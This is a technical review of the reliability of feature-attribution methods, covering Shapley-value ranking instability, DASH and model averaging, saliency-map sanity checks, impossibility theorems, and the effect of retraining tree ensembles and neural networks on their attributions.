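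The theorem's stability condition is very strict. One good model that reverses a pair of features rules out a perfect ranking, even if a thousand others agree. In the tumour data, mean area and mean concave points switched order only 2% of the time, so a fixed order would be right for nearly every model. For exactly interchangeable features, Caraker and colleagues prove the stronger result that any fixed order is wrong for half of the models.

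The theorem allows a ranking that describes only one model to be faithful and complete. That ranking changes when the lender retrains the model, as it should if the new model relies on different features. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their result describes the whole set of good models, not one deployed model. The other option is to give up completeness and leave close pairs of features unranked.

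### Averaging the weights

Caraker and colleagues' own solution is DASH, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. In its simplest form, the analyst trains M models separately, computes global Shapley weights for each and averages them. Averaging leaves the gap Δ in the earlier signal-to-noise rule unchanged but divides the noise σ by √M, so the flip rate between averages is

flip rate = Φ(−√M · |Δ|/σ)

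The full version, which Caraker and colleagues describe in *First-Mover Bias*, has more steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, and let each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models that predict nearly as well as the best one.
3. From these, pick up to 30 that differ as much as possible in the features they use.
4. Compute marginal Shapley values for each model, and average them.

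The table shows how consistent the rankings were across repeated runs, where a higher score is better. The artificial data had groups of features with correlations of 0.9.

| Method | Artificial data | Breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|
| One tuned model | 0.958 | 0.376 |
| Average over models that differ only in the seed | 0.98 | 0.862 |
| Full DASH | 0.98 | 0.925 |

Choosing diverse models added 0.063 on the tumour data but nothing on the artificial data, where just retraining with new seeds and averaging worked as well as the full procedure. The score of 0.376 for one tuned model is surprisingly low, since the 50 models with fixed settings described earlier had an average Kendall correlation of 0.83. Tuning can choose different settings in each run, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Averaging will probably help less when the settings are fixed.

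In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging at least 25 models, which they say brings the flip rate below 1%. But in their own comparison on artificial data with correlations of 0.9, averaging 25 models lowered the flip rate within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Another method, which leaves a pair unranked if the confidence intervals of its weights overlap, had a flip rate of 3.1%, but it ranked only about 55% of the pairs. On real credit card data, two monthly bill amounts with a correlation of 0.95 still flipped 16% of the time after averaging 25 models.

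### The hardest pair in the tumour data

Worst perimeter and worst area, the pair that flipped most often in the tumour data, need averaging over far more than 25 models before their order is stable. Caraker and colleagues put the ratio |Δ|/σ for this pair at about 0.15. The table compares the flip rates they measured with the rates the formula gives for that ratio.

| Models averaged | Measured flip rate | Flip rate from the formula |
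|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 44% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 42% |
| 5 | 43.8% | 37% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 32% |
| 25 | 29.8% | 23% |
| 50 | 0% | 14% |

Averaging ten models made no difference, and with 25 the order still flipped 29.8% of the time. With 50 it never flipped, but this may be because Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models. If they drew each group without replacement, every group of 50 contained the same models, so the order could not change. They present the result as evidence that averaging finds the true order, but by their formula it would take about 120 models to reduce the flip rate to 5%.

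For two features that are exactly equal, Δ is zero, and the formula gives a flip rate of 50% no matter how many models the analyst averages. The averaged weights get closer together, but chance still decides which is slightly larger. Averaging therefore doesn't produce ties, and the analyst needs a rule for declaring them. Caraker and colleagues' test for whether Δ differs from zero can serve as that rule because it shows whether the order of the averages can be trusted, even though it was a poor guide to how often single models disagree.

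Averaging over seeds reduces only the variation that comes from the seeds. If all the models use the same training rows, any quirk of those rows affects every model and stays in the average. Suppose half of the variance of a weight difference comes from the training sample and half from the seed. Averaging 25 models then leaves 52% of the variance, so the standard deviation falls by only 28%.

### Averaging the models instead

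In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) recommend averaging the models' predictions before computing feature weights for the combined model. They want to estimate how important each feature would be in the best possible predictor, which they treat as the process that generated the data. A biologist looking for disease genes has a similar aim.

One measure they study is the rise in error after leaving a feature out and retraining. Its estimate is off if the trained models have more error than the best possible ones. Averaging the weights of ten imperfect models leaves their average excess error in place, whereas averaging their predictions lets some of the errors cancel. For squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive that combining B models shrinks the error in the weight to about

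ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

of its former size, where ρ is the correlation between the models' predictions. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55. The derivation assumes that the models' systematic errors cancel when one subtracts the error of the full model from that of the model without the feature.

In tests on three artificial datasets with 20 features, using random forests and small neural networks, averaging the models gave more accurate weights for the leave-out measure and for SAGE, which divides a model's reduction in error among the features with the Shapley formula. Averaging made hardly any difference to permutation importance, although the combined models predicted much better. Permutation importance is the difference between two errors of the same model, so most of the excess error cancels even without averaging.

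Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. Ten LightGBM models explained 54% of the variance on average, and the combined model explained 62%. Two proteins related to insulin had weights clearly different from zero in the combined model, but the average of their weights in the ten separate models was hardly distinguishable from zero. Some of the ten models were probably poor, since learning rates went up to 1 and tree depths up to 30. DASH would have discarded the worst models before averaging, so this comparison favours combining predictions over averaging weights.

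### Different targets

Each side tested its method mostly under conditions that suit it. In Paillard and colleagues' three main simulations, correlations between features were at most 0.3, too low for much arbitrary switching between them. Caraker and colleagues used correlations up to 0.95, but they defined accuracy as agreement with an even division of weight among equally useful features. They acknowledge that this target is a choice, not the only correct answer.

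Caraker and colleagues object that explaining one large ensemble doesn't remove the instability. Their most extreme example, the boosted model with about 15,000 trees, had the least consistent rankings (0.938). But that is a single boosted model, whereas Paillard and colleagues average separately trained models, and they found that this made rankings more consistent too.

Shapley values are linear in the model, so averaging the local values of several models gives exactly the local values of the averaged model. The full DASH procedure averages local values, so it amounts to explaining the averaged model. The simpler version averages their absolute sizes, and the result can differ from the absolute sizes for the averaged model if a feature raises one model's prediction and lowers another's.

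Measures that involve squares can give opposite rankings. In the earlier example, the outcome is x + 0.6z and the table contains x twice. Of the two copies, model A uses only the first and model B uses only the second, and both models predict perfectly.

| Quantity | First copy of x | Second copy of x | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance of model A | 2.00 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Reliance of model B | 0 | 2.00 | 0.72 |
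| Average of the two reliances | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Reliance of the averaged model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Rise in error after leaving the feature out and retraining | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

All of these numbers are correct. The average of the reliances describes what a typical model from this training procedure uses, and it ranks both copies of x above z. The averaged model relies more on z than on either copy. The last row is the kind of quantity Paillard and colleagues want to estimate, and it gives the copies no weight because neither adds anything to the other.

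### What an average says about the model in use

If a lender uses model A, only the first row of the table describes the model making the decisions. Both averages give weight to the second copy of x, which model A ignores. DASH doesn't change the deployed model, as Caraker and colleagues emphasise, so the average can be stable but wrong about that model.

They suggest that a refusal letter based on DASH could call income and the debt-to-income ratio "jointly the primary risk factors". That would be accurate if the deployed model relies on both. But if it uses only income, the letter would include a factor the system didn't score, which the federal rule on refusal letters doesn't allow. They report that DASH made the main reason for refusal stable for every refused applicant in their simulation of loan applications. But if the average used all 25 models they had trained, they had no second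 average to compare it with.

Caraker and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination audits. Suppose postcode, which can stand in for race, is correlated with income. In some training runs the model relies mostly on postcode, and in others on income. They conclude that auditing a single model is no better than a coin flip, and they recommend averaging across models. But the seed also determines how much the deployed model relies on postcode. If it relies heavily on postcode, a faithful ranking shows this, while an average over models the lender never used could hide it. Averages are better suited to questions about the training procedure, such as how often it produces models that depend on postcode.

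For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own Shapley values next to the average across models, with a warning that the feature ranking may change after retraining. The deployed model's values still need to be checked against how much it relies on each feature, because averaging across other models can't correct a misleading score.

A lender can also make its decisions with the averaged model. The weights then describe the model in use, and they vary less between training runs. Suppose the lender averages 25 models, each of which uses one copy of x at random. The combined model's reliance on each copy is typically between about 0.3 and 0.7, whereas a single model has a reliance of 2 on one copy and 0 on the other. Retraining still changes which copy ranks higher about half of the time, as one would expect from the theorem, but the two weights are now close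 enough that their order matters much less. However, the lender has to train and run 25 models instead of one.

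## Whether attributions for a fixed neural network name the inputs it uses

A neural network has no splits, so it has no gain or other built-in feature weights. It passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and many networks then replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. The weights in the first layer don't show how much an input matters, because later layers can amplify or cancel its effect.

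An analyst can measure a network's reliance on each input exactly as for a tree ensemble, since both are functions of their inputs. This works for a network that scores loan applicants on 20 features, but it works badly for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and redrawing one of them hardly changes the output. The pixels matter in combination, and there are far too many combinations to test. A pixel also has no fixed meaning, because the same position may show a bird in one photo and sky in the next. Most work on networks therefore concerns attributions rather than global weights.

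### Gradients, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several methods that start from the gradient:

- The gradient, ∂f/∂x_j, is the rate at which the output changes when input j changes slightly.
- Gradient × input multiplies this rate by the value of the input, x_j.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the input.
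- Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x̄, such as a black image, to the actual input x. The weight of input j is (x_j − x̄_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_j dα.
- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards from the output, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.
- Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map of the image.

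Suppose a network adds 10 points of risk for the first missed payment and nothing for further ones. For an applicant with three missed payments, the gradient is zero, because a small change in that number doesn't change the risk. Along the line from a baseline of no missed payments to this applicant, the gradient is 10 for the first third and 0 for the rest. Its average is 10/3, and multiplying that by the three missed payments gives the full 10 points.

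Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every set of known features, and a network has no leaves to allow a shortcut like TreeSHAP's. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a random sample of sets, and DeepSHAP approximates them faster by using the network's layers. A related method, LIME, randomly alters the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. Sampling adds error, as shuffling does for permutation importance. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs of LIME that produced different attribution maps for the same image and network.

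### Replacing the network's weights with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attributions depend on what a network has learned. They computed an attribution map for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and computed the map again. A map that stays the same can't reflect anything the network learned. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier, and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes.

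Randomising the weights changed the maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM, but not those from guided backpropagation, even when all the weights were random. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image without using any model. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive weight to most of a digit's strokes.

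The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on whether the comparison included signs. After randomisation, the maps still looked like the original image. Their rank correlation with the original maps remained high when signs were ignored, but fell to about zero when they were included. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. Suppose 80% of a digit image is black, coded as zero, and two networks have unrelated gradients. Both maps give the black pixels a weight of zero, so when signs are ignored, these pixels rank lowest in both maps and the rank correlation is 0.98. With signs, the correlation is zero on average.

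Later work supported some of these results and questioned others. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. In an ordinary photo of a single bird, most of the edges belong to the bird, so a map of edges and a map of relevant pixels can look alike. The paper instead combined two objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a network to identify only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the check.

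Researchers still test whether a method's attribution map changes when the network's weights do, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing is weak evidence that the map shows which inputs the network uses, because a method that assigned new random numbers to the pixels each time it ran would also pass.

### Removing pixels and training again

Another test removes the inputs with the highest weights and checks whether the predictions get worse. If the network stays fixed, blacking out pixels creates images unlike any in its training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore removed the highest-weighted pixels from the training and test images and trained a new network. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

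Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a new network can often use the ones that remain, just as a model can use monthly income when annual income is removed. The attributions may therefore still have been right about the original networks.

### Networks with weights set by hand

Some researchers create artificial data in which they know which inputs determine the label, then check whether attributions for a trained network identify those inputs. But the network may not use all of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both indicated the label. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre. An attribution that omitted the central objects would be correct but would get a lower score.

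Zhang and colleagues set all the weights of a 17-layer network by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common one. To detect a colour, it uses three values that are each 1 if the pixel has the right amount of red, green or blue, and 0 otherwise. It adds them up, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, which gives 1 only if all three match. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters equally, and background pixels don't matter. They scored each attribution with F₁, which combines the share of its weight on relevant pixels and the share of relevant pixels it covers, and set the pass mark at 0.5.

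| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Baseline in the true background colour | Black baseline |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | Baseline in the true background colour | Black baseline |
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring signs | Separating positive from negative pixels |
| LIME | Image divided into regions by the SAM algorithm | Image divided by the Felzenszwalb algorithm |
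| Grad-CAM | Positive pixels, the only ones it is designed to find | |

The background was a very dark grey (20 out of 255 for each colour), so the grey and black baselines look almost the same. Integrated gradients can give weight to background pixels with the black baseline but not with the grey one, which makes x_j − x̄_j zero for each of those pixels.

The list of correct pixels also depends on a baseline. The list excludes background pixels because they add nothing to the count. But replacing a background pixel's value with one from another image might give it a counted colour and change the output. The network's reliance on that position would then be above zero.

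Zhang and colleagues also used this network to examine the removal tests. They ranked the attribution methods by F₁ score and by three common tests that alter pixels without retraining. The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings, first for a network that ignores unfamiliar colours and then for one that responds to them unpredictably.

| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Responds unpredictably |
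|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A trained network probably behaves more like the second one. In that case, the insertion test was useless for choosing a method, and it was a poor guide even without this problem. The results show that a method can fail, but because these networks were untrained, a method that passes may still fail on a trained one.

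### Why equal attributions can hide opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline, which can be a dataset or a single example. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's weight depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

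If a model uses only income, completeness alone determines the weight of income. If an applicant earns 50,000 and the predicted risk and the average prediction are both 20%, income gets a weight of zero. The weight would be zero whether the predicted risk rises with income around 50,000, falls, or stays flat, so the applicant can't learn from it whether a higher income would lower the predicted risk.

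The theorem extends this to many features. Choose any two ways in which the output might respond to feature j near a given input. For each, one can construct a model that behaves that way near the input, then adjust the model further away until feature j gets any weight one likes. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have the same attribution, and no rule for interpreting it can tell them apart. Formally, for any such rule,

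specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's lowest success rates among models with one behaviour and models with the other. Flipping a coin does just as well.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the model class is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models don't. The income example would also work for a tree ensemble whose output steps up or down near 50,000, so the problem isn't specific to networks.

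Because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often such failures occur with trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the direction in which the output changed, or whether it changed much at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, although predicting the effect of changing a single pixel is a severe test.

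They recommend measuring the behaviour directly by running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the analyst wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when a feature varies by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random trials are enough to detect it 92% of the time. For ten pixels that vary together, they estimate that about 20,000 trials are needed for a success rate above 90%.

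The theorem concerns a model's behaviour near one input, but measuring reliance on a feature means comparing inputs across the whole dataset. In the income example, we can't infer anything about the other applicants from one applicant's weight of zero. The average size of income's weight across all applicants is zero only if the model gives everyone the same prediction. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using averaged Shapley values to identify the features a network uses.

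### Smooth models and grouped features

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, had already argued for using the plain gradient when the inputs are continuous and the model is smooth. They prove that any weights proportional to the change in output for a small change in each input are either equivalent to the gradient or come from a worse approximation of the model. In their experiments, Shapley values and LIME sometimes failed even on logistic regression, where the true effects are known, though LIME was robust overall.

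A gradient can give the wrong direction for the effect of a large change in an input. For example, suppose a model for detecting anomalies outputs a probability that depends on x², so values far from zero in either direction count as anomalous. At x = −0.5, the probability is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73. The gradient at −0.5 is negative, which matches the effect of the smaller increase but not the larger one.

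*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds to Bilodeau and colleagues with another impossibility result. Their theorem requires models that can represent complicated functions, while this one applies to extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Separate weights for each feature can't represent these functions, but weights for groups of features can.

### Close agreement on tabular data

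Attributions for networks look more reliable when the data has few features and the network is simple. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) split a model's output into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and interactions between features. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, this decomposition is unique even when features are correlated. They estimate it by running the model on a dataset.

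They then ranked features by the average size of their main effects and compared this ranking with rankings by average Shapley value. For networks on five tabular datasets with 8 to 14 features, the rank correlation averaged 0.93 for both KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP and ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. For XGBoost models with TreeSHAP, it averaged 0.91.

When features are independent, the decomposition shows why such rankings should also be close to reliance. Let V_S be the variance of the part of the output that belongs to the set of features S. The reliance on feature j is 2 Σ V_S over the sets that contain j, while the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its features. If interactions are small, both depend mainly on the feature's own effect. This was largely true of the five networks. Main effects alone explained 88% and 94% of the output variance for two of them, and main effects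 and pairwise interactions together explained 91% to 99% for the other three.

The comparison used estimated main effects, and Ferrere and colleagues note that it doesn't measure accuracy against a true explanation. It also leaves out interactions between features. In a network that predicts bicycle rentals, one feature got 2% of the total weight by main effects, but 10% from KernelSHAP and 9% from DeepSHAP. The feature is probably the day of the week, judging by the paper's feature order. Rentals peak at different hours on weekends, so the day could matter mostly in combination with the hour. In that case, the Shapley values reflect the network's reliance on the day better than the main effects do.

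The weights can also differ greatly when the rank correlation is high. For a network that predicts California house prices, KernelSHAP gave one feature 29% of the total weight and DeepSHAP gave it 39%, although both rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the main effects.

### Attributions for language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token often matters only in combination with its neighbours. In a film review containing "very little positive", highlighting "positive" alone would suggest the wrong reason for a negative rating. Sarpong and Commey note that attention weights show which tokens the model attends to, not why those tokens matter for the prediction. These weights look like natural feature weights because they control how much information a token takes from each of the others.

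In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in an existing test that deletes words at random but is more likely to keep those with high weights. The test keeps more of the text when a method gives many words high weights, so the output changes less. On film reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words for random weights, which scored 0.132, and 21 words for the gradient, which scored 0.087.

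Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected number of words. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. When the test kept the highest-weighted words, all the methods beat random weights on average. When it removed those words, random weights beat or tied with three of the seven existing methods on each model. Most methods beat random weights only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words. This could mean the models need a lot of context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

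Deleting words or blacking out pixels produces unnatural inputs. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) avoids this for text by having a second model rewrite the words an attribution highlights so that the predicted label changes. The fewer words it has to replace, the better the attribution. Simple measures of the gradient's size did best on film reviews with a model trained for the task. On news articles, no method consistently beat a random choice of words.

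The results also depend on how the evidence is spread over the text. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that several older methods were competitive when a single phrase contained the answer. When the sentiment of a review was spread over many words, all of them did much worse than the paper's new method.

A language model can also write several intermediate steps before it answers. The attribution for the answer may then point to those steps instead of the user's text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence back through the steps, which improved results in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents a method that learns to combine attention weights to predict the effect of removing parts of the text. It performs about as well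 as methods that need far more computation.

Another way to check an attribution is to compare it with a known answer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides real sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, so a good attribution should highlight the subject. The objection from AttributionLab also applies, because the model may have used another word to predict the verb form.

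Some researchers attribute outputs to features inside the model instead of words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the Shapley values of 116 internal features with the effect of artificially changing each feature. The sizes of the Shapley values and the effects had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28, and the Shapley values did not reliably predict the direction of the effect.

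### Which failures have a counterpart in trees

| Failure | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for inputs the model doesn't use | Conditional and path-dependent Shapley values can credit an unused feature | Integrated gradients with the wrong baseline can credit the background |
| Different weights for the same function | Path-dependent values change with the layout of the tree | Guided backpropagation changes with the arrangement of the units |
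| Unnatural test inputs | Shuffling creates pregnant men | Deletion creates images with holes and broken sentences |

An apparent case of the first failure can come from a different definition of "irrelevant". Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values can mislead about which features are relevant to a prediction. They define relevance by the rules that guarantee the prediction. A feature can be irrelevant in this sense for one applicant even though the model uses it for others.

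The second failure is easy to reproduce with two tiny networks. For positive inputs, the first computes x₁ + 1.5x₂ with one ReLU unit for each feature. The second computes the same function but uses two units for x₁, with output weights of 2 and −1. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂ in both networks. Guided backpropagation gives these same values in the first network, but in the second it sets the −1 to zero, so x₁ gets 2 and ranks first. At least one of the rankings must be wrong, as with the two equivalent trees.

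The gradient and integrated gradients don't have this problem, because their formulas use only the function the network computes. But integrated gradients and gradient × input can change with the units of measurement. If one network takes a temperature in degrees Celsius and an equivalent one takes it in kelvins, an input of 20 becomes 293, and gradient × input is almost 15 times as large. Integrated gradients are the same for both networks only if both baselines represent the same temperature.

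Gain's bias towards features with many distinct values has no direct counterpart in neural networks, because a network doesn't search through possible splits. Gradients are useless for trees because a tree's output is constant between thresholds. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even for the features the tree depends on most.

Unlike tree ensembles, language models that choose their words at random can produce different outputs from the same input. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees of Shapley values depend on the same input always producing the same output. A feature's measured contribution can therefore differ between two runs on the same text, even though the model hasn't changed.

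## How neural network attributions change when the network is retrained

An attribution for a fixed network can at best show which inputs that network uses. Retraining on the same data may produce a network that uses different inputs and is just as accurate. XGBoost without subsampling gives the same model on every run, but a neural network starts from random weights. The weights are random because units in the same layer that started out identical would receive the same updates and stay identical.

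### Why training doesn't settle on one network

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Only the sum of the two weights affects the error, and the best sum is 1. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Here it always changes both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays constant. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the starting values swaps the final values. Both models make the same predictions on real data, but if the feature has variance 1, the reliance on x₁ is 0.98 in the first model and 0.18 in the second.

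If the two features have a correlation of 0.9 and are equally useful, training shrinks the gap between their weights 19 times more slowly than it corrects the sum of the weights. By the time the error in the sum has fallen by 99%, the gap has shrunk by about a fifth. Most of the random difference in the starting weights therefore remains in a model that predicts almost perfectly.

Larger networks have many separate solutions with nearly the same error, and the starting weights and the order of the training rows influence which one training reaches. The order has an effect because the network adjusts its weights after each small batch. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

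Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied the starting weights, row order and dropout one at a time, training 100 networks for each setting. They used four attribution methods to compare the top features of pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally led to the least overlap in top features. On two image datasets, the overlap differed less between the three sources of variation. The networks that varied only in row order or dropout all shared one set of starting weights, so those results might differ with other starting weights.

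Changing the starting weights also produced the widest spread in accuracy on the tabular data, so fewer of these networks came close to the best one. But the predictions of those that did often differed more than those of the networks in the other groups. The number of networks close to the best one is therefore a poor guide to how much their predictions differ.

### The same labels with almost any gradient

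Black, Leino and Fredrikson prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) that a classifier's labels constrain its gradients very little. For any classifier that outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of a score h, and any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function g, there is another score ĥ that gives every input the same label as h but has the gradient of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin zone around the decision boundary.

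The construction divides the inputs into regions that each have a single label. In each region, it shifts g up or down by a constant so that g's sign matches the label. Adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, so only the thin zone where the regions meet needs a different slope.

For example, suppose a lender approves everyone with an income above 30,000, and let g be the applicant's age divided by 100. The new score is 1 + age/100 above the threshold and −2 + age/100 below it, with a steep slope connecting the two. The lender still approves the same people with this score. But for nearly every applicant, the score's gradient is 0.01 for age and zero for income, so a gradient attribution assigns all the importance to age, which never affects the decision.

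Reliance gives the right answer here. If half of the applicants earn more than 30,000, redrawing income has a 50% chance of changing the score by 3, so the reliance on income is 4.5. If ages are spread evenly between 20 and 70, the reliance on age is only 0.04. Integrated gradients give income a weight of 3 if the baseline and the applicant are on opposite sides of the threshold, but zero if they are on the same side.

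The theorem requires only that the two networks' labels match. If their scores also matched everywhere, their gradients would too. The theorem doesn't show that training produces networks with matching labels but different gradients. However, *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) found a similar effect in trained agents, several of which visited the same states and took the same actions but had different feature attributions.

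### Gradients of 500 retrained networks

To see how much gradients differ in practice, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the starting weights. They trained another 500 in which each network's training data lacked a different row. For each test case, they listed the five features with the largest gradients in each network, then compared the lists between pairs of networks. As a baseline, they compared the lists for different cases within the same network. The table shows the average share of features that two lists had in common.

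| Dataset | Different cases, same network | Same case, new starting weights | Same case, one training row removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult income | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

On the German Credit data, which has only 800 rows, two networks agreed on average on just over one of the five features. On the seizure data, two networks' gradients for the same patient were no more similar than one network's gradients for two different patients. Results were much steadier on the other three datasets.

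The networks sometimes differ in their predictions as well as their attributions. For 57% of the test cases in the German Credit data, at least two networks predicted different labels. Gradients can also differ between networks that depend on the same features, so these numbers don't show how much the networks' reliance on each feature changed.

Averaging the gradients of several networks roughly doubled the agreement on the main measures. Black and colleagues also had the combined networks vote on each label and decline to answer if the vote was too close. With ten networks, no two ensembles gave conflicting answers. The ensembles declined to answer about 3% to 6% of cases on most datasets, but 29% on German Credit. With five networks, they declined every case, because a unanimous vote of five would occur by chance 6.25% of the time, which is above the 5% limit the researchers had set.

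### Networks and tree ensembles on the same data

Three studies retrained both kinds of model on the same data and compared their global Shapley weights. Caraker and colleagues used the tumour data described earlier. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) predicted whether medical supplies travelled by air or by land and sea. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicted goal differences from counts of events such as shots and passes.

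| Data | Measure | Tree ensembles | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | Pairs with a flip rate above 10% (lower is better) | 162 of 435 | 380 of 435 |
| Freight | Top-five overlap (Jaccard index) | 0.80 and 0.76 | 0.38 |
| League football | Spearman correlation | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| University football | Spearman correlation | 0.988 | 0.231 |

The networks were less stable in every row, but only the freight study used the same attribution algorithm for both kinds of model. The other two studies computed the trees' values with TreeSHAP, which has no sampling error, but approximated the networks' values.

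#### Tumours

Caraker and colleagues checked how much of the networks' instability came from KernelSHAP, the sampling method they used. They kept one network fixed and explained it 20 times, each time with a different set of 50 background rows. Only 47 feature pairs had flip rates above 10%, and only 18 did with 200 background rows. Worst perimeter and worst area never changed places in these runs, but they had a flip rate of 40% across 20 retrained networks. Most of the instability therefore came from retraining.

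The average flip rate over all pairs was 28% for the networks, while two XGBoost models disagreed on only 8.4% of the pairs. The gap may be larger, because part of XGBoost's instability came from changing the split between training and test rows.

The flip rate for worst perimeter and worst area was slightly higher in XGBoost, at 48%, than in the networks, but many more of the other pairs flipped in the networks. Caraker and colleagues suggest this may be partly because networks spread the signal more widely over their hidden units. If this also leaves many features with similar weights, small changes can reverse their order without a large change in what the network uses.

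#### Freight

Balfaqih and Arief trained each model 100 times, with a new split of 5,964 shipments each time, and used KernelSHAP to explain the models from the first 20 runs. Two networks typically shared two or three of their top five features, while two tree ensembles usually shared four or five. Sharing three of five corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.43.

The network in the table appears to be the smallest of three, with two hidden units. It was also the least accurate, at 83.3% compared with about 87% for the trees, and its training sometimes converged to a poor solution. Some of the variation in its attributions therefore comes from bad training runs rather than from differences between equally good networks.

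Logistic regression, a linear model, had the most stable ranking of all 47 features, with a rank correlation of 0.917 compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the trees. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so only the change in training rows can move its weights. Most of the trees' instability was among features with weights near zero, which few users would act on.

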